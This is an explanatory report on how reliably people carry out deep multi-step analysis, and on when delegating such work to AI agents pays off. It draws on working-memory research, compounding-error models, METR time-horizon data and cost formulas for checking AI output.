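# How well people perform deep multi-step analysis, and what this means for delegating knowledge work to AI

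## What deep multi-step analysis is, and what has to be compared before delegating it

Deep multi-step analysis is reasoning in which a conclusion depends on many linked steps, or on many variables considered together. Auditing a company's accounts, checking a long mathematical proof and forecasting the effects of a new tax all require it, as does much of the daily work of engineers, lawyers and managers. Psychologists have studied the limits of such reasoning for decades. Companies can now delegate a good deal of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), and whether they should depends partly on how reliably people do it.

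A firm that makes electric bicycles might have to decide whether to start selling them in a neighbouring country. The consultancy McKinsey lists the factors that most companies weigh in such a decision: their own capabilities, the size of the market, potential competition, market share and revenue, and costs. Working through these factors makes three separate demands on the analyst.

### Three demands in one decision

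One demand is the number of steps that depend on earlier ones. To forecast profit, the analyst estimates how many people in the country might buy an electric bicycle, then what share of them would choose this firm's, then the revenue at a given price, then the costs of shipping, repairs and advertising. If the analyst doubles the number of buyers by mistake, every later figure is wrong too, however careful the later work. Even a low chance of error at each step can make a long chain of steps unreliable.

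Another is the number of variables the analyst must relate at once. The best price depends on the quality of the bicycles, what rivals charge and whether the government subsidises buyers, and each of these changes how much the others matter. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (2010), in *Relational knowledge*, a review of research on reasoning, measure this kind of complexity by counting the things a person has to relate. "Tom is taller than Peter" relates two. Combining it with "Bob is taller than Tom" to order all three people relates three, and puts a heavier load on the mind than either statement alone. The count doesn't depend on a problem's length. Adding up 200 figures takes many steps but relates only a few numbers at a time, while a two-line pricing problem can involve relating four variables at once.

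The analyst also has to reason about what others will think. The established bicycle makers may cut their prices when the newcomer arrives if they expect it to give up. Other foreign firms may reach the same conclusion from the same figures, and the market will then be more crowded than any of them assumed. This is higher-order reasoning, or reasoning about other reasoning, such as what a rival expects or what the rival believes the firm expects. More data about the country would not remove the difficulty, because the outcome depends on people who are also guessing.

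### Working memory, chunks and shortcuts

Working memory is the mental system that people use to take in new information and decide what to do with it. *The value of a simple theory of working memory* (Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott, 2024) describes psychologist Nelson Cowan's account, in which adults can hold only three to five separate things in mind at once, whether words or images. A 1956 paper by George Miller gave a well-known older figure of seven, plus or minus two. *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression* (Mathy, Chekaf and Cowan, 2018) suggests that the figures may differ because simple memory tests give people time to group items, so that about seven items become about four groups, while tests that keep interrupting them with other work do not. So probably nobody at the bicycle firm holds the whole decision in mind at once. Someone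 thinking about prices, rivals and subsidies has for the moment stopped thinking about the repair costs.

Psychologists call this grouping chunking. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, separate two senses of the word. In deliberate chunking, a person recodes material on purpose. For example, the sixteen binary digits 0000011110010011 are hard to remember, but they represent 1939, which anyone who knows some history can remember as the year the Second World War began. Automatic chunking develops unintentionally as people gain experience in a field, and researchers use it to explain how chess experts remember positions. A manager who has been through several market entries may likewise recognise two large incumbents with idle factories as one familiar situation, where a beginner sees a dozen unrelated facts.

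Chunking makes some of the original relations inaccessible, as Halford and colleagues point out. An analyst who combines price, quality and brand into a single score for "appeal" can easily weigh appeal against cost, but can no longer see what happens if a rival cuts only its price. The other way around the limit is segmentation, which means breaking the problem into pieces and dealing with them one after another. The analyst then has fewer variables to relate at once, but more steps in which to make a mistake.

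People also use heuristics, shortcuts that replace the full analysis with a simpler judgement. In *What Competition?*, Moore and colleagues (2007) studied founders of firms, professionals who had considered starting one and decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. People in these groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. This shortcut is reasonable in part, since competence matters and people usually know more about their own than about a stranger's, but it errs in a predictable direction. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, reports that when the researchers varied the difficulty of the task, an industry attracted too many entrants only when it looked easy to compete in. This would be expected if each person noticed that the work was easy but forgot that it was easy for everyone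 else.

### People with tools, and people in organisations

Few firms would rely on one person's unaided thinking to decide whether to enter a market. The simplest aid is cognitive offloading, which means taking a physical action, such as writing a list or using a calculator, to reduce the mental demands of a task. According to *Offloading items from memory*, a study of who chooses to offload, the practice reliably improves performance on tasks that strain working memory, compared with conditions in which experimenters forbid it. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) cites experiments in which external reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more. A spreadsheet lets one person handle much larger problems, because it can recalculate hundreds of linked figures without losing any. Division of labour lets an engineer estimate the repair costs while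 a market researcher studies the customers, and a board or an outside adviser can then look for mistakes in both.

Organisations also cause failures, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists several from management research. Junior staff may keep quiet about a senior colleague's error when the difference in authority is large. An employee whose aims differ from the firm's, such as a sales director whose bonus depends on expansion, may withhold information. A manager can effectively supervise only a limited number of people.

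A test of an unaided mind therefore measures something different from a test of an organisation. A firm with a spreadsheet may solve a five-variable problem even if an experiment finds that hardly anyone can relate five variables mentally. The mental limit still matters, because somebody has to decide which variables go into the spreadsheet and how they connect. An analyst who never thought of subsidies, for example, will get a precise answer that leaves them out. Similarly, comparing an AI system that has a search engine with a person who doesn't shows little about an office where both would have one.

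### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. During training, software adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units until the network predicts text well. Developers then refine the model with further examples and feedback. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model went through the clues line by line, considered a pencil and a candle, and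 settled on a coffee bean.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes or a programming environment. A plain language model could describe the new market for the bicycle firm from its training alone. A reasoning model could work through the profit calculation. An agent could look up the import rules, collect rivals' prices and build the spreadsheet.

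At the end of 2026, AI agents complete long professional tasks, and they do best where a computer can check the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished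 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Models also lag in judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

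### Why human error does not settle the question

Delegation means giving a task to an AI system and using the result, with or without checking it. Whether it improves the work depends on how often people err on the task, how often the AI errs on the same task, and the catch rate, which is the share of errors that a check finds before anyone uses the result. A person who is wrong a quarter of the time may gain or lose by delegating, depending on the other two figures. Evidence that people reason badly about complex problems is therefore not enough to justify handing those problems to AI. Nor can we reject delegation just by listing AI mistakes, since people might have made as many.

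Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put the three quantities into one formula. Let *w* be the chance that the worker gets a task right alone, *a* the chance that the AI does, and *c* the catch rate. A worker who notices an AI error does the task again from the beginning. When the AI makes the first attempt, the chance of a correct final result is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*

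The first term covers cases in which the AI is right. The second covers cases in which the AI is wrong, the worker notices, and the worker's own attempt succeeds. In an illustrative case from the paper, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the success rate to 65%. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors, the success rate is about 78%. Delegating matches the worker's solo rate when the worker catches about 38% of the errors, so an AI that is less accurate than the worker can improve the result if someone checks its output well enough.

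This simple version assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. It also assumes that a worker redoing a rejected task succeeds as often as on any other task, although the tasks that defeat the AI may be hard for the worker too. Finally, the formula compares AI work that has been checked with human work that has not. Many firms review both, so a fair comparison would count the errors that remain after each review.

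The same checker's catch rate can also vary. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who makes no effort catches nothing, and each further bit of effort brings a smaller gain. They also cite research in which people relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even where the AI was less accurate, and checked less under time pressure. Bengio and colleagues link over-reliance, which means accepting output that one should have rejected, to the fluent and confident way AI systems present wrong answers.

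Much also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list several relevant features, including how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can undo it. These features vary widely within the market-entry decision. A colleague can recheck the revenue calculation in minutes. The prediction that rivals will leave their prices alone can't be tested until the firm has entered the market, and by then it may have signed a ten-year lease on a warehouse. A single error rate for the whole decision would hide this difference. The firm might sensibly delegate the calculation and keep the prediction.

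### Kinds of evidence

Studies seldom measure all three quantities on the same work, so an assessment has to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | What follows from given rates of error and detection | The rates have to come from somewhere else |
| Laboratory experiments | How well people meet one demand at a time | The tasks are short and artificial, often without tools or colleagues |
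| Audits of professional work and of proofs | How often finished work contains errors | Auditors miss errors too, and may pick out suspicious cases |
| Shared tests | How people and AI do on the same questions | The questions need clear answers, which much real work lacks |
| Checking experiments | What share of AI errors people catch | People may check differently when they know that researchers are watching |
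| Field trials and records | What happens when organisations delegate real work | Organisations choose which work to hand over and which results to publish |

Test results and field records can differ greatly for the same technology. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test scores and practical usefulness an evaluation gap. One cause is that a model's training data may have included the test questions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on benchmarks and inside companies. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the figure for Google's. Naam argues that this is because tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because they rest on a conversion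 from a general index of model ability. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible.

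## How errors add up over many steps, and when handing a task over pays

A profit forecast like the bicycle firm's comes out right only if the analyst gets every step right, from the number of buyers to the cost of repairs. The simplest mathematical model of such a chain gives each step the same chance of error, *e*. It also assumes that the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. One step then goes right with probability 1 − *e*, two in a row with probability (1 − *e*)², and a chain of *n* steps with probability

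(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Someone who makes a mistake on one step in a hundred is careful by most standards, but has only a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake and a 37% chance of finishing 100. To finish 100 steps without a mistake 95% of the time, they would have to err only about once in 2,000 steps.

Checking makes a faultless chain much more likely. If a colleague follows the work and repairs 80% of the mistakes before they affect later steps, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of a faultless chain rises to about 82%. An analyst working alone would have to make one-fifth as many mistakes to do as well.

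### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats every mistake as fatal, but many do no harm. If the analyst gets the price of a brake cable wrong, the firm will probably still make the same decision. If only a quarter of errors matter, a 100-step forecast has a 78% chance of containing none that do.

Good reasoners also notice contradictions and look for the mistake behind them. An analyst whose forecast has more people buying electric bicycles than live in the country will recheck it without being prompted. AI agents have become markedly better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the action that failed. Kwa and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper, after examining transcripts of agents' attempts, including 31 failed ones by a version of GPT-4.

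Mistakes also tend to cluster. An analyst who misreads the import rules will miscalculate every figure that depends on them. Suppose that half of all analysts err at 2% of steps and the other half never err. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step forecasts are now faultless, because more of the errors fall in forecasts that already contain one.

All of this makes long chains more reliable than the formula implies, but making a task longer can also lower accuracy on the same steps. Zhao (2026) showed this with chains of simple arithmetic in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, started from a given number and at each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Zhao tested 100 chains of 24 steps, each as a whole task and as the first half of a 48-step task, with eight attempts at each version. The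 model got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one.

A similar test on another open model, gpt-oss-20b, compared 48 steps with 96 and found a gap of about 32 percentage points. The longer lists in the prompt explained most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but error rates measured on short exercises may be lower than those for the same steps in longer work.

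### Splitting the work and repeating it

Splitting a chain into pieces and testing each one limits how much work one mistake can spoil. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error, and the analyst can test whether a finished chain contains an error but can't see where. An analyst who starts a 100-step chain again after every failure will need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. If the analyst can test after every ten steps and redo only the faulty block, the average falls to about 111 steps.

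Zhao also found that when Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell back to about its level on a short task. In practice, somebody has to supply that correct result, which is easy in arithmetic but hard when forecasting what rivals will do.

Some tasks don't split well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. By contrast, METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Splitting can also create errors where the pieces join. If the bicycle firm's engineer estimates repair costs for the cheap battery while its market researcher asks customers about the expensive one, the forecast will be wrong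 even if both do their own part perfectly.

Repeating the work helps when the attempts fail independently. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and neither is more likely to miss an error that the other missed, together they would miss only 4%. In practice, both will often overlook the same subtle error, and two analysts who rely on the same faulty market report will probably make the same wrong forecast.

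AI systems have this problem too. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But extra attempts help only on the mixed tasks, so the agent would probably solve about two thirds of the tasks however often it tried.

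Zhao cites a similar finding from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). In METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Getting the same answer from the same model three times is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A second attempt with different data or a different method is a better test.

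### The cost of looking ahead

The chain formula applies to a fixed series of steps, but an analyst also has to choose which possibilities to follow. Suppose that in each quarter the bicycle firm can raise its price, cut it, advertise more, open a shop or leave the market. Over ten quarters, five options per quarter give 5¹⁰ plans, or nearly ten million. An analyst who spent one second on each would need almost four months without a break.

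Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of research on planning, that *K* options at each of *N* decisions give *K*ᴺ sequences. The number grows exponentially with *N*, so one more quarter would multiply the number of plans the firm has to consider by five. Even a computer a million times as fast could extend an exhaustive search by only eight quarters in the same time.

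So people examine only some of the possibilities. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, they drop branches that look unpromising, limit how far ahead they look, and break the problem into subtasks. In one experiment, participants tracing the most rewarding path through a moving field of disks preferred to look less far ahead rather than calculate less precisely. Another theory is that people plan a few steps ahead and then use past experience to judge where those steps lead. Programs that play chess and Go take similar shortcuts, and those that use neural networks to guide the search play better than any person. Some psychologists regard these human shortcuts as an efficient use of limited mental capacity.

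Dropping unpromising branches is risky when a good plan starts badly. Experimenters studied this habit with a task in which the best route led through large early losses to later gains. An analyst who rejects every plan that loses money in its first year will never find a plan for the bicycle firm that starts with losses and makes money later.

This kind of error does not appear in the chain formula. The analyst may do every calculation correctly and still recommend the wrong plan because they never considered the best one. A colleague who only rechecks the calculations won't find the mistake.

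### Failure per minute instead of per step

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a real task has, so the chain formula is hard to test on professional work. The philosopher Toby Ord replaced steps with time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. If *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

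0.5^(*t*/*T*)

This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps, and *T* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Setting the expression equal to 0.8 gives *t*/*T* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

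Ord compared the constant-rate model with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data. A constant failure rate would fit the idea that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

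Other measurements fit Ord's constant failure rate model less well. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but under Ord's model they would be about three times shorter. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

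Human success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps this is because people are better than agents at fixing earlier mistakes. Ord also points out that the human curve mixes people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

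In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that adds a second number, *k*, to the formula:

0.5^((*t*/*T*)ᵏ)

When *k* = 1, the failure rate is constant. When *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. This is closer to GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 than a constant failure rate would give, which is 0.32.

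A better fit does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks. Extrapolating from this at a constant rate would predict 7% success at eight hours, but the true figure would be 29%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. The failure rate would seem to decline across the whole set even though it was constant on each task.

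Zhao proved that success curves like those behind Ord's revision are compatible with a constant, falling or rising failure rate within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and in METR's, Zhao found no evidence of falling rates and some evidence of rising ones among leading models. But this interpretation assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own, which did not hold in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

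Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

These disagreements matter most for work that has to be right nearly every time. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is almost nine minutes under the constant rate, but about 30 seconds with *k* = 0.6. Ord now calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. Even the 50% horizon can be imprecise. METR (2026) estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1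 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A firm that needs 99% reliability would do better to test an agent on its own tasks than to extrapolate from a published horizon.

### A rule for delegating

An imperfect agent may still be worth using if it is cheap and its mistakes do little damage. A firm that wants the lowest average cost should delegate a task when

*a* + *v* + *L* × *E*ₐ × (1 − *c*) < *h* + *L* × *E*ₕ

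On the left, *a* is what the AI costs, *v* is the cost of checking its work, and *L* is the loss if an error gets through. *E*ₐ is the AI's task error rate, the chance that its finished work is wrong in a way that matters, and *c* is the catch rate. On the right, *h* is the cost of doing the task oneself and *E*ₕ is the human task error rate.

Suppose the bicycle firm needs a report on import rules. An agent can write it for $20, and an employee can check it for $200 or write it from scratch for $800. The agent's report is wrong 20% of the time, the check catches 30% of those errors, and the employee's own report would be wrong 10% of the time. If an error would mean a $5,000 customs bill, delegating costs $920 on average, including the check and any errors, and having the employee write the report costs $1,300. If an error would commit the firm to the wrong warehouse and cost $50,000, the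 averages are $7,220 for delegating and $5,800 for having the employee write it.

Delegating saves $580 in this example but raises the chance of an uncaught error from 10% to 14%. The expected cost of that added risk is 4% of *L*, which equals $580 when *L* is $14,500, so the firm should delegate only if *L* is below that figure.

The firm can also choose how carefully to check the agent's report. The table adds two hypothetical options: using the report unchecked, and spending $400 on a more thorough check that catches 55% of errors.

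| Loss from an error | Employee writes it | Agent, no check | Agent, $200 check | Agent, $400 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $900 | $220 | $360 | $510 |
| $5,000 | $1,300 | $1,020 | $920 | $870 |
| $50,000 | $5,800 | $10,020 | $7,220 | $4,920 |

Checking isn't worth the money when an error costs $1,000. At $50,000 per error, delegating with the thorough check is the cheapest option, even though the agent errs twice as often as the employee. If a check catches more than half of the agent's errors, fewer remain than in the employee's unchecked work, so a higher cost per error favours delegation.

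The rule leaves out some costs. When the $200 check finds an error, someone has to redo the report, and the new version may also be wrong. If the employee redoes it at the usual cost and error rate, the break-even point falls from $14,500 to about $11,600. The rule also uses averages, which suits a firm that delegates hundreds of small tasks. A firm that would go bankrupt from a single $50,000 loss should give that loss more weight.

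The values have to be measured, and they vary a great deal even within one company. Udinmwen reports that the OpenAI agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks but only 21% of checks on training runs. If we use these rates for *E*ₐ and leave the rest of the example unchanged, the break-even points are about $1,400 and $12,300. Even these rates are not quite the right inputs for the rule, because anyone can see that an agent has failed when it stops with an error message, while a plausible but wrong report may cost the firm the whole of *L*.

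A firm that has never audited its own analysts may badly misjudge *E*ₕ. If the employee's reports were wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, delegating with the $200 check would be cheaper at any value of *L*.

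## Experiments on how many variables people can relate and how many steps ahead they think

Laboratory experiments can show where unaided reasoning starts to fail and what kinds of mistake follow. Researchers have tested separately how many variables people can relate at once, how many steps ahead they think, and how well they work out what other people expect. These experiments cannot supply the human error rate needed to decide whether to delegate a particular kind of work, such as reports on import rules. That rate has to come from the work itself.

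### Relating four or five variables

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many variables people can relate. Their 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting the kind of data used in the test. Each problem consisted of bar charts of fictitious data on an everyday topic and an incomplete verbal description, which participants had to complete so that it matched the charts.

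The charts showed statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, people might rate chocolate cake 7 out of 10 when fresh and 6 when frozen, but carrot cake 8 when fresh and 5 when frozen. Freshness adds one point for chocolate and three for carrot, so the two-way interaction is the difference between them, two points. If these cakes are plain, and the same calculation for iced cakes gives five points, then icing changes the interaction by three points, which is the three-way interaction. A four-way interaction is the change that a fourth variable makes to the three-way interaction, and a five-way interaction adds a fifth variable in the same way.

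Harder problems usually also contain more information, so a drop in performance might only show that people had more to read. To control for this, Halford's team kept the number of bars equal and the amount of text about equal across the problems they compared. Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars and a three-way interaction needed eight. The team compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also had eight bars in total, and each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

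Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way problems. On five-way problems, participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell along with their accuracy, according to a University of Queensland news release about the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Some said that "everything fell apart" on the four-way problems and they had to go back. The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

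The exact number depends on what one counts. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, an earlier paper by Halford, Wilson and Phillips, counts the outcome as well, so a three-way interaction relates four things (freshness, flavour, icing and the rating) and a four-way interaction relates five. It also cites a 1994 study in which Halford and others asked academics experienced with interactions to name the most complex kind they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. The later test results are roughly consistent with these answers, since performance began to drop just after the three-way problems. Halford and his co-authors call the limit "soft" because most studies find a range of values.

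### Why some problems cannot be split

Many problems with several variables are easier than they look because they can be split into smaller ones. Halford and colleagues test for this by checking whether the smaller parts can be combined to recover the original exactly. Suppose that John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts relate people, games and places, but two simpler lists hold the same information. One lists who played what, and the other lists where each game was played. Combining them gives back the original three facts and nothing else.

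Suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list must now put soccer in both places, and combining the lists implies that John played soccer at the school, which is false. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces a false statement, so a person has to consider all three variables together to get the right answer. Strictly speaking, a problem's relational complexity is the number of variables in the largest piece left after splitting the problem as far as possible without losing information.

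Interactions are similarly hard to split into parts. How much freshness matters depends on the flavour, and how much the flavour changes that depends on the icing. Halford's team used interactions because, in most everyday problems, participants could have avoided the limit by taking the variables one or two at a time.

Even when a problem can be split into steps, someone has to work out how to split it. Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle by the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Five days after the day before yesterday is three days from now, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is trivial, but most of the effort goes into finding the steps, because the parts of the "if" clause make little sense separately. People who cannot grasp the structure of a task may therefore be unable to break it up, even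 if they could easily follow steps that someone else had devised.

### What the four-variable limit means outside the laboratory

The result agrees with Cowan's estimate that adults can hold three to five items in mind. Halford and colleagues argue that the two limits are closely related because each chunk in working memory can fill one place in a relation. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had participants memorise lists of words. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly gave a different word from the same list and very rarely a word that wasn't on it. They still knew the words but had lost the links they needed to pick the correct one, and relational reasoning depends on links like these.

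Some psychologists count capacity differently. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared Cowan's model with Juan Pascual-Leone's rival model, which has seven units. They considered whether the higher figure comes from tests that show the material for longer, but on one of the tasks, long and short presentations gave about the same estimate. The larger count may instead include the mental operations a person is carrying out as well as the items. So "four" is a good summary of many experiments that count in a similar way, more than it is a fact about the brain.

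The limit also applies only to what people can relate in their heads. A spreadsheet can instantly calculate a five-way interaction by combining 32 figures, half of them with a minus sign. With pencil and paper, the calculation takes 31 subtractions, each relating only two numbers. Explaining what the answer means is harder, but notation helps with that too. Halford said in the news release that people could not understand a five-dimensional world, but mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with five or more dimensions, even if perhaps nobody can picture them.

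Experts can get around the limit by chunking. A physicist combines distance and time into velocity, then two velocities and a time into acceleration, then acceleration and mass into force, and never has to relate more than four things at once. Halford and colleagues consider this a major function of expertise. Researchers measure the limit with unfamiliar structures so that people can't rely on chunks they have already learned. The participants in the 2005 study were experts in reading interactions but not in the invented facts about cakes. Someone with years of experience selling those cakes might have recognised the pattern.

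Halford worried most about work under time pressure or in unusual circumstances, such as coordinating a large firefighting operation. An overloaded worker may be unable to continue, which colleagues can see. Halford thought it more serious if the worker switches to a simplified version of the task that leaves out some variables. The decision may then be wrong even though the worker reasoned correctly from the variables that remained.

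### Estimating how far ahead people plan

Researchers can't directly observe how far ahead someone is thinking. In 1946 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which chess players described their thoughts aloud while choosing a move. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the descriptions showed no difference between stronger and weaker players. Today researchers usually write a program that chooses moves in a way a person might, adjust its settings to best predict one person's choices, and then measure how far ahead the program searches. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the program models the person's thinking.

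In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, far more than anyone could search.

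Their program gives each position a rough score by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line. It then extends whichever sequence of moves currently looks best for both players, scores the new positions and repeats. It drops moves with low scores, which saves effort but can miss a winning sequence that starts badly. Before each move it also ignores some patterns at random, to represent lapses of attention. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could not predict human choices well without these lapses.

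The researchers first fitted the program to 40 people who played against each other. It predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. A random choice among 25 empty squares would be right 4% of the time. In another experiment, 30 observers who knew the game tried to tell the program's moves from people's, and were right only 55% of the time. Players also tended to look at the squares that the program examined. A program that chose moves very differently would be unlikely to pass all these tests, though passing them doesn't prove that people search the same way.

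The best fit for individual players was usually a planning depth of four to six moves. This counts both players' moves, so a depth of six means about three each.

Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking this figure literally. It is higher than players' own accounts suggest and than earlier studies found. One reason is that random errors in the program's scores add up along a sequence, so its plan is in effect definite for the first few moves and loose for the later ones. The program also stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has stopped changing, while people tend to stop when more thought seems unlikely to help. When the researchers added a more human stopping rule, the estimated depth fell, but they could not tell from the players' choices exactly where to set that rule. The comparison between players is more reliable than the figure itself, because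 stronger players planned further ahead under a range of stopping rules.

### What improves with practice

Thirty other participants played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their average strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63% of the available points.

Van Opheusden and colleagues used the program to divide up this gain. They attributed 46 points, more than half of the explained improvement, to fewer lapses of attention, meaning that people overlooked less of what was already on the board. They attributed another 36 points to deeper planning, which increased by about one move over the five sessions. The quality of the rough scores got slightly worse, which reduced the gain by about 7 points. The parts don't add up exactly to the total, and all of the estimates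 have wide margins of error.

Another experiment gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned slightly further ahead but did not play any better. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, and that this cancelled out the benefit of planning further. This was one small experiment with short time limits, so it is weak evidence about an analyst who has a week instead of a day, but it is a reason not to assume that longer thought leads to better decisions.

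To test whether these findings held outside the laboratory, the researchers analysed 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a phone app. As in the laboratory, planning depth rose with practice and lapses fell. The app users also got better at scoring positions, perhaps because they had started out worse at it than the laboratory participants.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts rely mainly on searching further ahead or on recognising patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to this debate. Some chess studies found a difference in search between experts and novices, and others found none. As evidence for search, Kuperwajs and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure, or counting backwards while choosing a move, affected experts more than novices. One intermediate proposal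 is that novices become experts by searching deeper, then become grandmasters through pattern recognition.

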